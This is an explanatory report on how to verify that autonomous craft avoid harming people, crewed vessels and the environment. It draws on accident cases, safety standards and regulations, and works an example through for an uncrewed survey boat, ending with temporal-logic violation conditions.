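# Verifying that an AI system avoids harm to its environment, people and human-operated craft

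## What is being verified, and the terms needed to follow it

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out physical actions without continuous human control. Examples include driverless taxis, drones, uncrewed survey boats and spacecraft that dock by themselves. In a growing number of these machines, AI makes at least some of the decisions. They share roads, water, air and orbits with people who have not chosen to be near them. Someone therefore has to show that the machine does no harm, and usually someone else has to decide whether they have shown it. Engineers call this work verification, although strictly the word covers only part of it.

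Autonomy doesn't require AI, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. In the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way to do the task. A craft that runs entirely on hand-written rules can therefore be autonomous.

How much a person stays involved also varies. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) uses the standard labels. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts alone. One craft can operate in all three ways during a single trip. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle that drives itself on clear roads but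 pulls over at roadworks and calls a remote operator. Testers therefore also have to check the handovers, including what happens if the operator never answers.

Such a machine can harm the natural environment, people, and human-operated craft. A human-operated craft is any vehicle, aircraft, vessel or spacecraft that a person controls, whether or not that person is aboard.

A ship can harm the environment by running aground. In January 2013 the USS Guardian, a US Navy ship, ran onto a reef in the Tubbataha Reefs Natural Park in the Philippines. According to the University of Queensland's *Coral reef damage extensive after a US Navy ship ran aground* (2014), researchers who later compared images of the site found that there was more damage than first thought and that the reef was very slow to regenerate. The Guardian had a crew, but a ship steered by an AI system would damage coral in the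 same way.

For people, the obvious marine case is a boat running over a swimmer, who shows little more than a head above the water. An accident on land shows how the harm can continue after the first impact. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a pedestrian whom another vehicle hit and threw into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then lost track of the pedestrian, and the car pulled over, dragging the person underneath. A boat that stopped after a bump and then restarted its propeller would make the same mistake.

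An uncrewed vessel can endanger a crewed boat even when it is only holding its position, as happened on Lake Erie on the evening of 10 August 2024. A 45-foot recreational boat doing about 20 knots ran into an uncrewed research vessel belonging to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US science agency. *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that the impact threw the boat's operator, who had six decades of boating experience, to the deck, with minor injuries. The uncrewed vessel was shaped like a surfboard and showed about a foot of hull in three-foot waves. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that the operator could not easily have seen it.

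### Harm, hazard, severity and risk

Harm here means injury or death, damage to property or craft, or damage to the natural environment. Koopman and Widen explain that ISO 26262, the main road-vehicle standard for failures in electronic systems, covers only harm to people. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, uses the term "loss" and includes property, animals and the environment. This report needs the wider definition because the narrow one would exclude damage such as a boat ploughing up a protected seabed.

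A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, even if no harm follows and nothing is broken. CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts* describes an uncrewed vessel and its support boat leaving a fuelling jetty when a crowd of sailing boats came into the harbour around them. Neither could manoeuvre safely, which was a hazard even though it ended as a near miss.

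Severity is how bad the harm is. The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sorts it into four categories, which Hobbs and Li reproduce. A harm belongs to a category if it meets any one entry in that category's row.

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible, significant | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible, significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
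| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible, moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The Lake Erie collision wrecked a vessel worth $186,000 and did about $100,000 of damage to the boat, according to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026). The financial loss alone makes the collision Marginal. If the operator had gone overboard and drowned, it would be Catastrophic. The environment column is harder to apply. Leaving aside the cost of the ship, the Guardian's damage to the reef is Critical if the reef recovers and Catastrophic if it never does, and nobody inspecting the site the following week could have known which.

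Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, which lets an engineer compare a one-in-a-million chance of killing a swimmer with a one-in-ten chance of scratching a buoy. Koopman and Widen think this definition is too narrow, partly because it leaves out who bears the risk.

To test for any of this, engineers write scenarios. A scenario describes which craft and people are present, where they start, how they move, and the weather and light. A run is one execution of a scenario, in simulation or in the real world.

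Verification in the strict sense checks a system against its specification. Validation checks whether the system meets the actual need, in surroundings as realistic as the testers can manage. A system can pass the first and fail the second. A robotaxi that stops dead whenever its software cannot handle a situation may satisfy a requirement to avoid crashes, and still block a fire engine. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count that later rose to 74. Koopman and Widen note that none of them definitely led to injury, but a fire crew that has to deal with a stranded taxi is not dealing with the fire. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for something else: checking a model during training against data held back from it.)

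### Testing the AI and testing the craft

Engineers can run a huge number of computer tests on a neural network that detects boats in camera images before they install it in a vessel. The Department of Defense compares this to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test first as a subsystem and then in flight as part of the whole aircraft. Component tests produce measures of performance, such as the share of boats the network detects. Engineers then test the whole craft to get measures of effectiveness, which show whether it did its job where it was operating without hitting anything.

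A craft can perform badly even if its components score well individually. The guidebook describes a craft as working in a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and a late, noisy or miscalibrated signal at one stage can grow into a serious error later in the loop. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. Its detector found both halves of the bus and would have scored full marks if tested alone, but the tracking software kept only the front half, and the car drove into the back half.

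Sometimes the fault lies outside the AI. In June 2025 an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated, then hit and capsized a support boat, throwing its skipper into the water. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* attributes the accident to a human participant's accidental command, which switched the engine on. Testing the boat's vision system would not have caught that.

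The perception component still needs its own requirement, and Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, show how to derive one from the requirement on the craft. Let S be the set of safe states of the craft and its surroundings. They work backwards through the controller to find every perception output for which the controller keeps the craft and its surroundings in S. They write this set of outputs as wp(controller)(S), where wp stands for "weakest precondition". The perception component is good enough if, for every state x in S, perception(x) lies in wp(controller)(S).

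Suppose a boat must stay 150 m from a fishing boat, and the gap shrinks by another 40 m between the start of an avoiding turn and its end. The turn must then begin at a true distance of at least 190 m. If the controller begins the turn when the estimated distance falls to 220 m, the perception component may overestimate the distance by at most 30 m. If the turn begins at an estimated 250 m instead, the component may overestimate by up to 60 m. Whether a detector is good enough to be safe therefore depends on the controller and hull it is used with. Working backwards from a safety requirement to the allowed perception error is much harder for real systems, and Rueß and Burton describe the research on it as first steps.

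### What the human operator used to supply

According to Rueß and Burton, traditional safety engineering relied on a responsible human who could take over, software that behaves predictably enough to test, and a well-defined operating context. Certification also expected a correct and complete specification before the system ran. A learned controller in an open harbour undermines all of these assumptions.

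The biggest loss when a system becomes autonomous is the human operator. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, by how often the vehicle is exposed to it, and by its controllability, which depends largely on whether the driver can still avoid harm. Without a driver, it is unclear how to rate controllability. Drivers and skippers also do much that no specification mentions. A skipper who sees fog coming turns back, and a driver who notices a burning building a few blocks ahead takes another street. The Department of Defense points out that engineers traditionally left such things unstated because they could rely on people to infer them. With an autonomous system, somebody has to write them down, build them in and test them, so the burden of safety moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

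Neural networks are also harder to predict than conventional software. In conventional software, an engineer can read a rule such as "turn away if the distance is under 200 m" and conclude that 120 m and 121 m will get the same treatment. A neural network has no such rule to read. Once trained, it will usually give the same output for exactly the same input, so Rueß and Burton are a little too broad in blaming non-determinism for the loss of testability. But tiny changes to an image can flip the output, so a passed test is weak evidence about nearly identical cases, and at sea exactly the same image never recurs.

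Developers often choose AI because they cannot list everything the system will encounter. Koopman and Widen give the example of training data with too few people in yellow clothing. A system trained on it might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or as a person at all. An AI system must also detect for itself when conditions have gone beyond what its designers planned for, a job that used to fall to the pilot or driver.

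Human fallback is not always reliable, because a person can take over from a machine only if they know that the machine is in charge. In October 2024 the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS Manawanui ran aground off Samoa while surveying a reef with 75 people on board, and she sank the next day (New Zealand Defence Force, *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa*, 2025). The direct cause was a series of human errors that left the autopilot on when it should have been off (New Zealand Defence Force, *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released*, 2024). The crew did not realise it was still steering.

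Putting the person ashore does not solve the problem either. The Lake Erie vessel's remote pilot was working from home. The vessel was in a mode that automatically returned it to preset waypoints if it drifted outside a 150-foot radius, and The Maritime Executive notes that its navigational cameras were off. Although there was nominally a human on the loop, the NTSB found that the vessel had no proper lookout. According to Boating Industry, the agency recommended that NOAA match the monitoring to the vessel's actual level of autonomy, taking account of where and in what mode it operates.

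### The survey boat

In this fictional example, an uncrewed survey boat maps the seabed in the approach to a small harbour. Crewed fishing boats use the same water, swimmers come out from the beach, and a seagrass reserve lies alongside. Onboard AI uses cameras and radar to work out what is nearby, and sets the course and speed. Nobody steers from on board or from shore. The boat must stay at least 150 m from crewed craft.

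The set-up is realistic. On 19 September 2025, an uncrewed 4.58 m vessel called X18 was surveying underwater in a wind farm off the English coast when it collided with the Iceni Legend, a 22.4 m boat taking personnel to a turbine. The *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) from MAIB, Britain's marine accident investigators, states that X18 sank, the crewed boat took in water through its bow, and none of the six people aboard was hurt. MAIB has yet to publish the causes. The reserve matters too, because groundings can be particularly damaging in seagrass and coral habitats, according to NOAA's *Ship Groundings*.

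A boat can cover 150 m quickly. A fishing boat at 8 knots takes about 36 seconds, and the boat on Lake Erie, at 20 knots, would have taken less than 15. A turn away from a fishing boat may also point the survey boat at a swimmer or at the seagrass. The 150 m rule covers only crewed craft, so the swimmers and the reserve still need their own limits.

Verifiers first write the boat's safety standard in words, then turn it into violation conditions, the precise events or states that count as breaking the standard. Next, they choose measures that still reveal a rare failure among many good runs. They then define the operating envelope, the full range of conditions in which the boat may work. Finally, they test the boat in simulation and on the water, and decide whether it complies.

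## Writing the safety standard in words

A safety standard for an autonomous craft usually starts as a plain sentence, such as "keep clear of crewed vessels". If the sentence has no target rate, it is a qualitative safety standard. Its exact wording matters because testers judge all their later measurements against it. In the Lake Erie collision, the uncrewed vessel was holding its position when another boat ran into it, so it would have met the standard "do not run into other boats". It is less clear whether it would have met "do not cause collisions", since it was so hard to see.

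### Prohibitions, comparisons and tolerable risks

Some standards forbid an outcome outright. Others require the machine to do at least as well as a competent person, and still others require the risk to stay at a level somebody has judged tolerable. Real rules often combine these.

An absolute prohibition, such as "the boat must not injure a swimmer", is the easiest standard to understand. One injured swimmer violates it, however many safe trips came before, and a developer can't trade swimmers' safety for someone else's. But no craft can guarantee compliance. If a child falls off a jetty two metres in front of a boat doing 6 knots, the boat has about two-thirds of a second to react, and a human at the helm would have hit the child too.

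Rule-writers therefore add exceptions. UN Regulation No. 157, approved in 2021, covers systems that take over the driving for part of a trip and keep the car in its lane. Under this regulation, an active system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes the regulation's method for judging which collisions were preventable, which is to compare the system with a simulated "skilled and attentive human driver" in the same situation. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the automated system should have avoided it too.

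That comparison is appealing because people already tolerate the risk from competent drivers and skippers. But the competent driver is imaginary, so someone has to build a model of one before testing. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes the two models that come with Regulation 157. One, from Japanese experts, centres on the driver's reaction time. The other uses fuzzy logic, which works in degrees instead of yes or no, to grade how dangerous a situation has become. Engineers run a model through many versions of a scenario to find out which crashes the model driver can avoid.

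The choice of model skipper can decide whether a collision counts as a violation. Suppose a fishing boat comes out from behind a breakwater, the gap to the survey boat closes at 4 m per second, and a skipper needs 100 m to get clear once the turn has begun. If the model skipper takes 5 seconds to react, the gap closes by 20 m before the turn begins, so the skipper can avoid any boat that appears at 120 m or more. If the reaction takes 15 seconds, the gap closes by 60 m and the skipper needs 160 m. If the fishing boat appears at 140 m and the survey boat hits it, the collision is a violation under the first model but not under the second. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* reports that the result also depends on how engineers parameterise the scenario, and that the size of this effect varies with the type of scenario, the driver model and the test criteria.

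A sluggish model skipper lets bad systems pass, while a developer who has to match an extremely cautious one may build a boat that moves so slowly it obstructs others in the harbour. Even a sensible model skipper may be too low a standard for a machine that has radar and doesn't get tired.

Careful driving also involves more than avoiding crashes, since someone can tailgate for years and, through luck, never have an accident. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, point out that virtual tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and don't match what regulators ask for. They propose a framework that assesses driving behaviour more broadly, both in single scenarios and in aggregate, and that regulators could keep using once the vehicles are on the road.

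Tolerable-risk standards start from the fact that no moving craft is free of risk. The car industry usually defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk". Koopman and Widen trace this phrase through the definitions in ISO 26262, where an unreasonable risk is one judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can't measure whether a risk meets that definition. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and operating envelope. Under UL 4600, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it. Koopman and Widen point out that this leaves whoever writes the safety case to decide what "safe" means.

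Some standards state tolerable risk as a number. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure has a probability of 10⁻⁹, about one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). Developers have to show that the aircraft stays within strict safety limits under any failure more likely than that. For automated vehicles, EU Regulation 2022/1426 uses an accident rate per hour. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the rate is per hour to avoid the influence of speed.

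The choice of unit can change how two vehicles compare on safety. If a city taxi averaging 30 km/h and a motorway coach averaging 120 km/h each had one accident per 100,000 hours, they would be equally safe per hour. Per kilometre, the taxi's accident rate would be four times the coach's, with one accident every 3 million km against one every 12 million. Neither unit is wrong, but choosing between them is a decision about safety that the words "tolerable risk" leave open.

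### The rules at the end of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the draft's central principle requires a driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This combines a tolerable-risk test with a comparison with human drivers. A car that drove better than most people but consistently failed to notice wheelchairs might pass the comparison on its overall record, but it would still pose an unreasonable risk.

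The forum passed the same rules twice because two overlapping groups of countries follow two different treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer can sell a vehicle from one member country in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China aren't parties to that agreement and voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for this mutual recognition.

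The 1998 version is called a Global Technical Regulation. It entered the official registry on the day of the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the forum's session reports. Registration alone doesn't bind any manufacturer. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and must give written reasons if it decides that it can't.

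The 1958 version, UN Regulation No. 185, isn't in force yet, although headlines reported the June vote as its adoption. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect in roughly a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) still called the text a draft and gave the treaty's parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

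At sea, the benchmark is a conventional ship instead of a driver. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* at its meeting of 13 to 22 May 2026. The code sets the standard at the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". IMO's 2019 guidelines for trials, summarised in its *Autonomous shipping*, used similar wording, calling for "at least the same degree" of all three.

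A conventional ship is an imprecise benchmark, because the term covers both a new ferry with a full bridge team and a rusty coaster with a tired mate. The Code partly addresses this by requiring the applicant to draw up evaluation criteria from the Code's principles, its functional requirements and a risk assessment. The applicant must agree these criteria with the government that certifies the ship.

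The Code has been in effect since 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The mandatory version may still exclude small craft. The current Code covers cargo ships, with a threshold of 500 gross tonnage (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026), far larger than a typical survey boat. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller vessels "as far as practicable". The Code also exempts government ships on non-commercial service, so it would not have covered NOAA's vessel on Lake Erie, because of both the vessel's size and its government service.

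### Who and what the rules protect

Any safety rule needs a list of what it protects, and these lists vary. MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard that sorts harms by severity, defines a "mishap" as an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, damage to or loss of equipment or property, or damage to the environment. The term also covers environmental damage from planned events, so if a survey boat anchored in a seagrass bed as its operator planned, the torn seagrass would be a mishap.

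The MASS Code defines hazards broadly, as situations that can threaten human life, health, property or the environment, but its individual clauses use different lists. The clause on risk assessment mentions persons on board, the environment and the safety of the autonomous ship itself. The clause on avoiding collisions says that an avoiding action should not create an intolerable risk to the autonomous ship, other ships or the marine environment. Neither list explicitly includes swimmers. Other clauses cover human life in general, so a sensible official would surely count swimmers, but a developer who worked only from the collision clause could build a system that avoids a yacht by steering towards them.

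In May 2026 experts reviewed a proposal from Sentient Futures to count animals as "other road users" in the new UN rules for cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they noted that the draft already described animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some also asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, a question they postponed to a later meeting. It is a fair question about wording, because a definition that covers dogs and deer may also cover moths unless it states its limits.

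### Goal-based and prescriptive rules

A prescriptive rule specifies what a builder must fit or which test to pass. A goal-based rule specifies the result, and the builder must choose a method and prove that it works. Koopman and Widen describe the US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards as a set of specific tests for specific safety features, which makes them mostly prescriptive. An inspector can quickly check compliance with such rules, and they are the same for every manufacturer.

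The drawback of prescriptive rules is their hidden assumptions. For vehicles, the biggest is that there is a driver. According to UN News, the World Forum had to amend about 90 existing regulations along with its new rules, so that those regulations would still apply to vehicles without ordinary driver controls. IMO has a similar problem because it wrote its older rules assuming that every ship has a crew on board.

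The MASS Code is goal-based, with functional requirements under each goal and expected performances under each requirement. In the navigation chapter, the goal is "to provide for safe navigation". One functional requirement is that the navigation system must have a means of complying with the international collision regulations to prevent collisions, groundings and allisions (striking a fixed object, such as a pier). One expected performance is that decisions to change course or speed should be timely and within safe operating limits. A ship can meet the requirement by meeting every expected performance under it.

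Even this bottom layer contains no distance, time or angle. The Code does give a number for something easy to count, requiring ships to keep their logged data for at least 30 days. But the builder proposes how early a ship should turn, and the certifying government decides whether to accept the proposal.

The new UN road rules work in much the same way. Japan's representative, presenting the drafts in March 2026, explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the rules set no single bright-line performance metric.

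This gives manufacturers room to use new technology, but it also lets them help define the standard they are tested against. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance that the UK proposed in May 2026 on the "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking account of national differences. They could compare their system with a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly. Two companies could therefore use quite different methods to show that they meet the same standard, and the approving official would have to judge whether each method is good enough.

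### When duties conflict

A craft with several duties sometimes cannot carry out all of them. The clearest example of ranking duties comes from a fighter aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

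*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists three principles for a ground collision avoidance system, in order: do no harm, do not impede, avoid collision. Avoiding the ground comes last, though one might expect it to come first. "Do no harm" means that the system must not hurt the pilot or the aircraft. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which accompanies an open-source effort to build similar systems, gives the example of a faulty orientation sensor. If the system can't confirm the aircraft's attitude, it switches itself off, because otherwise it might pull the aircraft into the ground.

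"Do not impede" comes second because pilots can turn the system off. If it kept taking the controls during ordinary low flying, they would turn it off, and it could no longer prevent crashes. Although avoiding collisions comes last, the designers aimed for a system that would have prevented up to 98% of past accidents of this type. The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had no accidents of this type in more than eight years after the system was installed.

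Copying this order onto a boat with nobody aboard would be a mistake, because "if unsure, switch off" is a good rule only where something competent is left in charge. When Auto GCAS does nothing, a trained pilot, who is nearly always conscious, is flying the aircraft, but the survey boat drifts if its software does nothing.

The MASS Code's clause on avoiding action covers the ship itself, other ships and the marine environment, but doesn't rank them. Its test of "intolerable risk" doesn't help much either, because the Code defines this as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable. If a ship must either run down a yacht or ground on a reef, a human officer would choose the reef, but an autonomous ship might not unless someone has written the ranking down.

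A ranking can also be too strict. Suppose the survey boat's rule puts any extra distance from crewed craft above any damage to seagrass. A fishing boat is 400 m away, which is already a safe distance, but cutting through the reserve would increase it to 450 m. The rule would make the survey boat plough up the seagrass for an unnecessary 50 m. The ranking should therefore apply only when the boat can't meet all of its duties at once. Some factors shouldn't be in a ranking at all. Koopman and Widen cite a German government ethics report which proposed that, when a crash is bound to harm someone, a vehicle should not use personal characteristics to choose the victim.

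### Defining safety when nobody is supervising

Koopman and Widen think the problem lies in the standard definitions of safety as well as in the wording of individual rules. In their view, the definitions assume a human driver who deals with whatever they leave out. The driver coped with surprises, stayed off roads the vehicle couldn't handle, made way for others and answered to the law. Without the driver, a vehicle can satisfy the definition and still be what most people would call unsafe.

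One gap is that developers can't list every hazard in advance. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by inadequate design rather than malfunction, has developers search for unknown hazards until the remaining risk is reasonable. Koopman and Widen doubt that this will always be possible before release, because there may be a huge number of very rare hazards. For example, if there were 10,000 hazards and a car met each one once every 10 million km, it would meet one of them about every 1,000 km. Koopman and Widen want the definition of safety engineering to cover the whole life of the system, including fixes for problems found after release.

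Measuring only total risk can also hide who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine that automation halves road deaths while pedestrian deaths double. If there were 100 deaths a year before, 20 of them pedestrians, there would now be 50, including 40 pedestrians. Total risk would be halved, but pedestrians probably wouldn't consider this an improvement.

They also mention a driving system that its manufacturer had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which led to a US safety recall. They argue that people would still see a machine built to break traffic law as an unreasonable risk, even if a study showed that rolling through prevented rear-end collisions.

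Their solution is to treat safety as a set of constraints. A system is acceptably safe if a safety case shows that it meets all of them. One constraint will usually limit total risk. Others might limit the risk to a particular group or require a behaviour. In their example, a robotaxi should pull out of the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software calculates. For the survey boat, the equivalent would be to keep out of a lifeboat's way.

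Engineers can add up risks and compare them, but constraints from different groups can contradict each other, and then no design meets them all. Someone also has to decide which groups can set constraints. Koopman and Widen present their definitions as the start of a discussion, and these two problems will probably make that discussion difficult.

Koopman and Widen's most debatable change is to stop limiting a safety case to a particular operating environment. Def Stan 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's safety standard (Issue 7, 2017), limits it to "a given application in a given operating environment", and UL 4600 took its definition from there. Koopman and Widen argue that a pilot used to keep the aircraft out of storms and now the machine has to do it. They're right that the machine now has this job, but nobody can gather evidence for every possible environment. It seems better to keep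 the limit and add a duty to detect when the craft has left its specified environment and respond safely. The MASS Code already has a similar provision, under which a ship that leaves its operating envelope should enter a planned fallback state and avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure or the marine environment.

The Code also requires every ship to have a human master, and the crew or remote operators must always be able to take over. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* objects that this seems to contradict the Code's definition of autonomy as operation without human intervention. The Lake Erie vessel is a more practical reason for doubt, because it also had a remote pilot and still had no proper lookout.

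### Whether words can be tested

An engineer may well object that "competent", "careful" and "intolerable" are too vague to test. Two honest assessors can watch the same run and disagree about whether it met the standard. A company can choose the reading that suits it, and Koopman and Widen warn that companies focused on compliance have a strong incentive to pick the cheapest one. On this view, rule-writers should give a number instead.

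Nobody can pass or fail a boat on the word "careful" alone, but a number chosen too early can measure the wrong thing. Auto GCAS is an example. Its designers had to turn "do not impede" into something measurable, and earlier efforts had used height above the ground to define a nuisance. Lyons and colleagues describe how the Auto GCAS team had pilots fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The team used the results to set the limit as time before impact rather than height.

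An aircraft closing on the ground at 200 m per second covers 300 m in 1.5 seconds, while one closing at 50 m per second takes 6. A fixed limit of 300 m could therefore trigger too late for the first and needlessly for the second. The words "do not impede" did not need to change. Because the designers still had those words to check the bad measure against, they could replace it.

Developers can also meet a numerical limit without meeting its purpose. A survey boat that races across a trawler's bow at 151 m obeys a 150 m rule but would alarm any skipper. A tester who has only the number must pass the boat, but if the standard is also written in words, the tester can report that the number needs revising. The verifier should still set the numbers before testing starts, because otherwise a developer will be tempted to change them after a failure.

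### Three sentences for the survey boat

The survey boat is too small for the MASS Code, so its operator and the harbour authority write their own standard:

1. The boat must not injure anyone, in the water or aboard another craft, whether by moving, by stopping or by being hard to see.
2. The boat must keep clear of human-operated craft at least as well as a competent and careful skipper would, and must not obstruct them.
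3. The boat must not damage the seagrass reserve, and must keep the risk of lasting environmental damage elsewhere below a level that the harbour authority has agreed.

The first sentence is an absolute prohibition that covers even unavoidable accidents. If a child falls off the jetty right under the bow, the boat will have broken its standard. This is harsh, but it means the operator has to explain the accident afterwards instead of relying on an excuse in the wording. The standard includes "by being hard to see" because of Lake Erie.

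The second sentence is a comparison because skippers already share the harbour by judging each other's seamanship. The 150 m rule is the operator's attempt to express that seamanship as a number. The third sentence forbids damage to the reserve, whose boundary is on the chart, and applies a standard of tolerable risk to everything else. It also specifies who decides what is tolerable, which the phrase "unreasonable risk" alone does not.

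If the boat can't obey all three sentences, the earlier one takes priority. A boat that must either cross the seagrass or risk hitting a fishing boat crosses the seagrass. But if the only way to miss a swimmer is to cut across the fishing boat's bow, people could get hurt either way, and ranking the sentences doesn't help because the first one covers both the swimmer and the people on the fishing boat. The boat needed to slow down a minute earlier, while it still had a safe way out.

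## Turning the standard into conditions a test can detect

A test can detect that the gap between the survey boat and a fishing boat shrank to 120 m, but not whether the survey boat "kept clear". Someone has to decide before the test whether 120 m is a failure. The written decision is a violation condition, and each of the boat's three sentences needs at least one.

### From a harm to a condition

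The work starts with the harms that the standard forbids, such as an injured swimmer, a collision with a crewed boat or torn seagrass. The next step is to work out what the boat could do to cause them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for this called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). It treats accidents as failures of control, so it can also find accidents in which no part breaks. The analyst lists the commands that the controller can give and looks for ways in which each could lead to harm. For the survey boat's command "turn away from a crewed craft", the unsafe control actions might be these:

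| How the command goes wrong | What the survey boat does |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | Holds its course towards a fishing boat |
| The controller gives it when it causes harm | Turns away from the fishing boat and towards a swimmer |
| The controller gives it too early or too late | Starts the turn when the gap is already too small |
| The controller ends it too soon or keeps it up too long | Straightens up before the fishing boat has passed, or keeps turning until it is over the seagrass |

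A test needs a specific condition to look for, such as a late turn, which can be seen in a log. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier hazard analysis for autonomous vessels, which identified AI software failure as a hazard that could lead to many of the accidents it considered. That is surely right, but "software failure" is too general to test for.

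Each unsafe action then needs an observable quantity, a limit and a time window. For the late turn, these are the distance to the nearest crewed craft, the operator's 150 m and the whole trip. The distance should run from hull to hull, because two GPS antennas can be 150 m apart when the hulls are closer. The log also needs frequent entries. A craft passing at 20 knots covers about 10 m per second, so with one entry every 10 seconds, it could pass at 145 m halfway between two entries and both would show more than 150 m.

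### Always at least 150 m

Engineers often write such conditions in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how events unfold over time. The survey boat's first condition is:

G (d(t) ≥ 150)

Here d(t) is the distance in metres to the nearest crewed craft at time t, and G means "always". The formula is true of a run if the distance is at least 150 m at every moment. Two other common operators are F ("eventually") and U ("until"). Engineers can attach a time window to an operator, so F[0,20] means "at some point in the next 20 seconds".

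The formula only gives a pass or a fail. The safety margin (researchers usually call it "robustness") also shows by how much:

safety margin = smallest d(t) over the run − 150

If the closest pass is 120 m, the margin is −30 m, a violation. If it is 155 m, the margin is +5 m, a narrow pass. Testers can use the margin to steer a search towards runs that nearly fail. But the margin doesn't show how long a violation lasted. A boat that is 120 m from a fishing boat for one second gets the same −30 m as one that stays at that distance all morning.

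For the reserve, the condition is that every part of the boat always stays at least 10 m outside the charted boundary. The margin is the boat's distance from the boundary minus 10 m, with distances inside the reserve counted as negative, so a boat that strays 5 m into the reserve has a margin of −15 m.

The condition for swimmers is harder to write. Hitting one is a violation, but the test needs a condition that fails earlier. It should require that whenever a person in the water is within 30 m, the propeller stops within 2 seconds and stays stopped until the person is more than 30 m away. The requirement to stay stopped is there because of the robotaxi that stopped after hitting a pedestrian and then started moving again. A distance limit alone would not work well, because a swimmer could paddle up to a stationary boat and put it in violation. At 6 knots the boat covers about 6 m in the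 2 seconds before the propeller stops, so testers also have to check that it can drift to a halt in the remaining 24 m.

### Limits between aircraft

Aviation has had longer to work on this, and its duties are also first stated in words. According to *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), US rules forbid flying so close to another aircraft that it creates a collision hazard, and require aircraft to see and avoid others and give way to those with the right of way.

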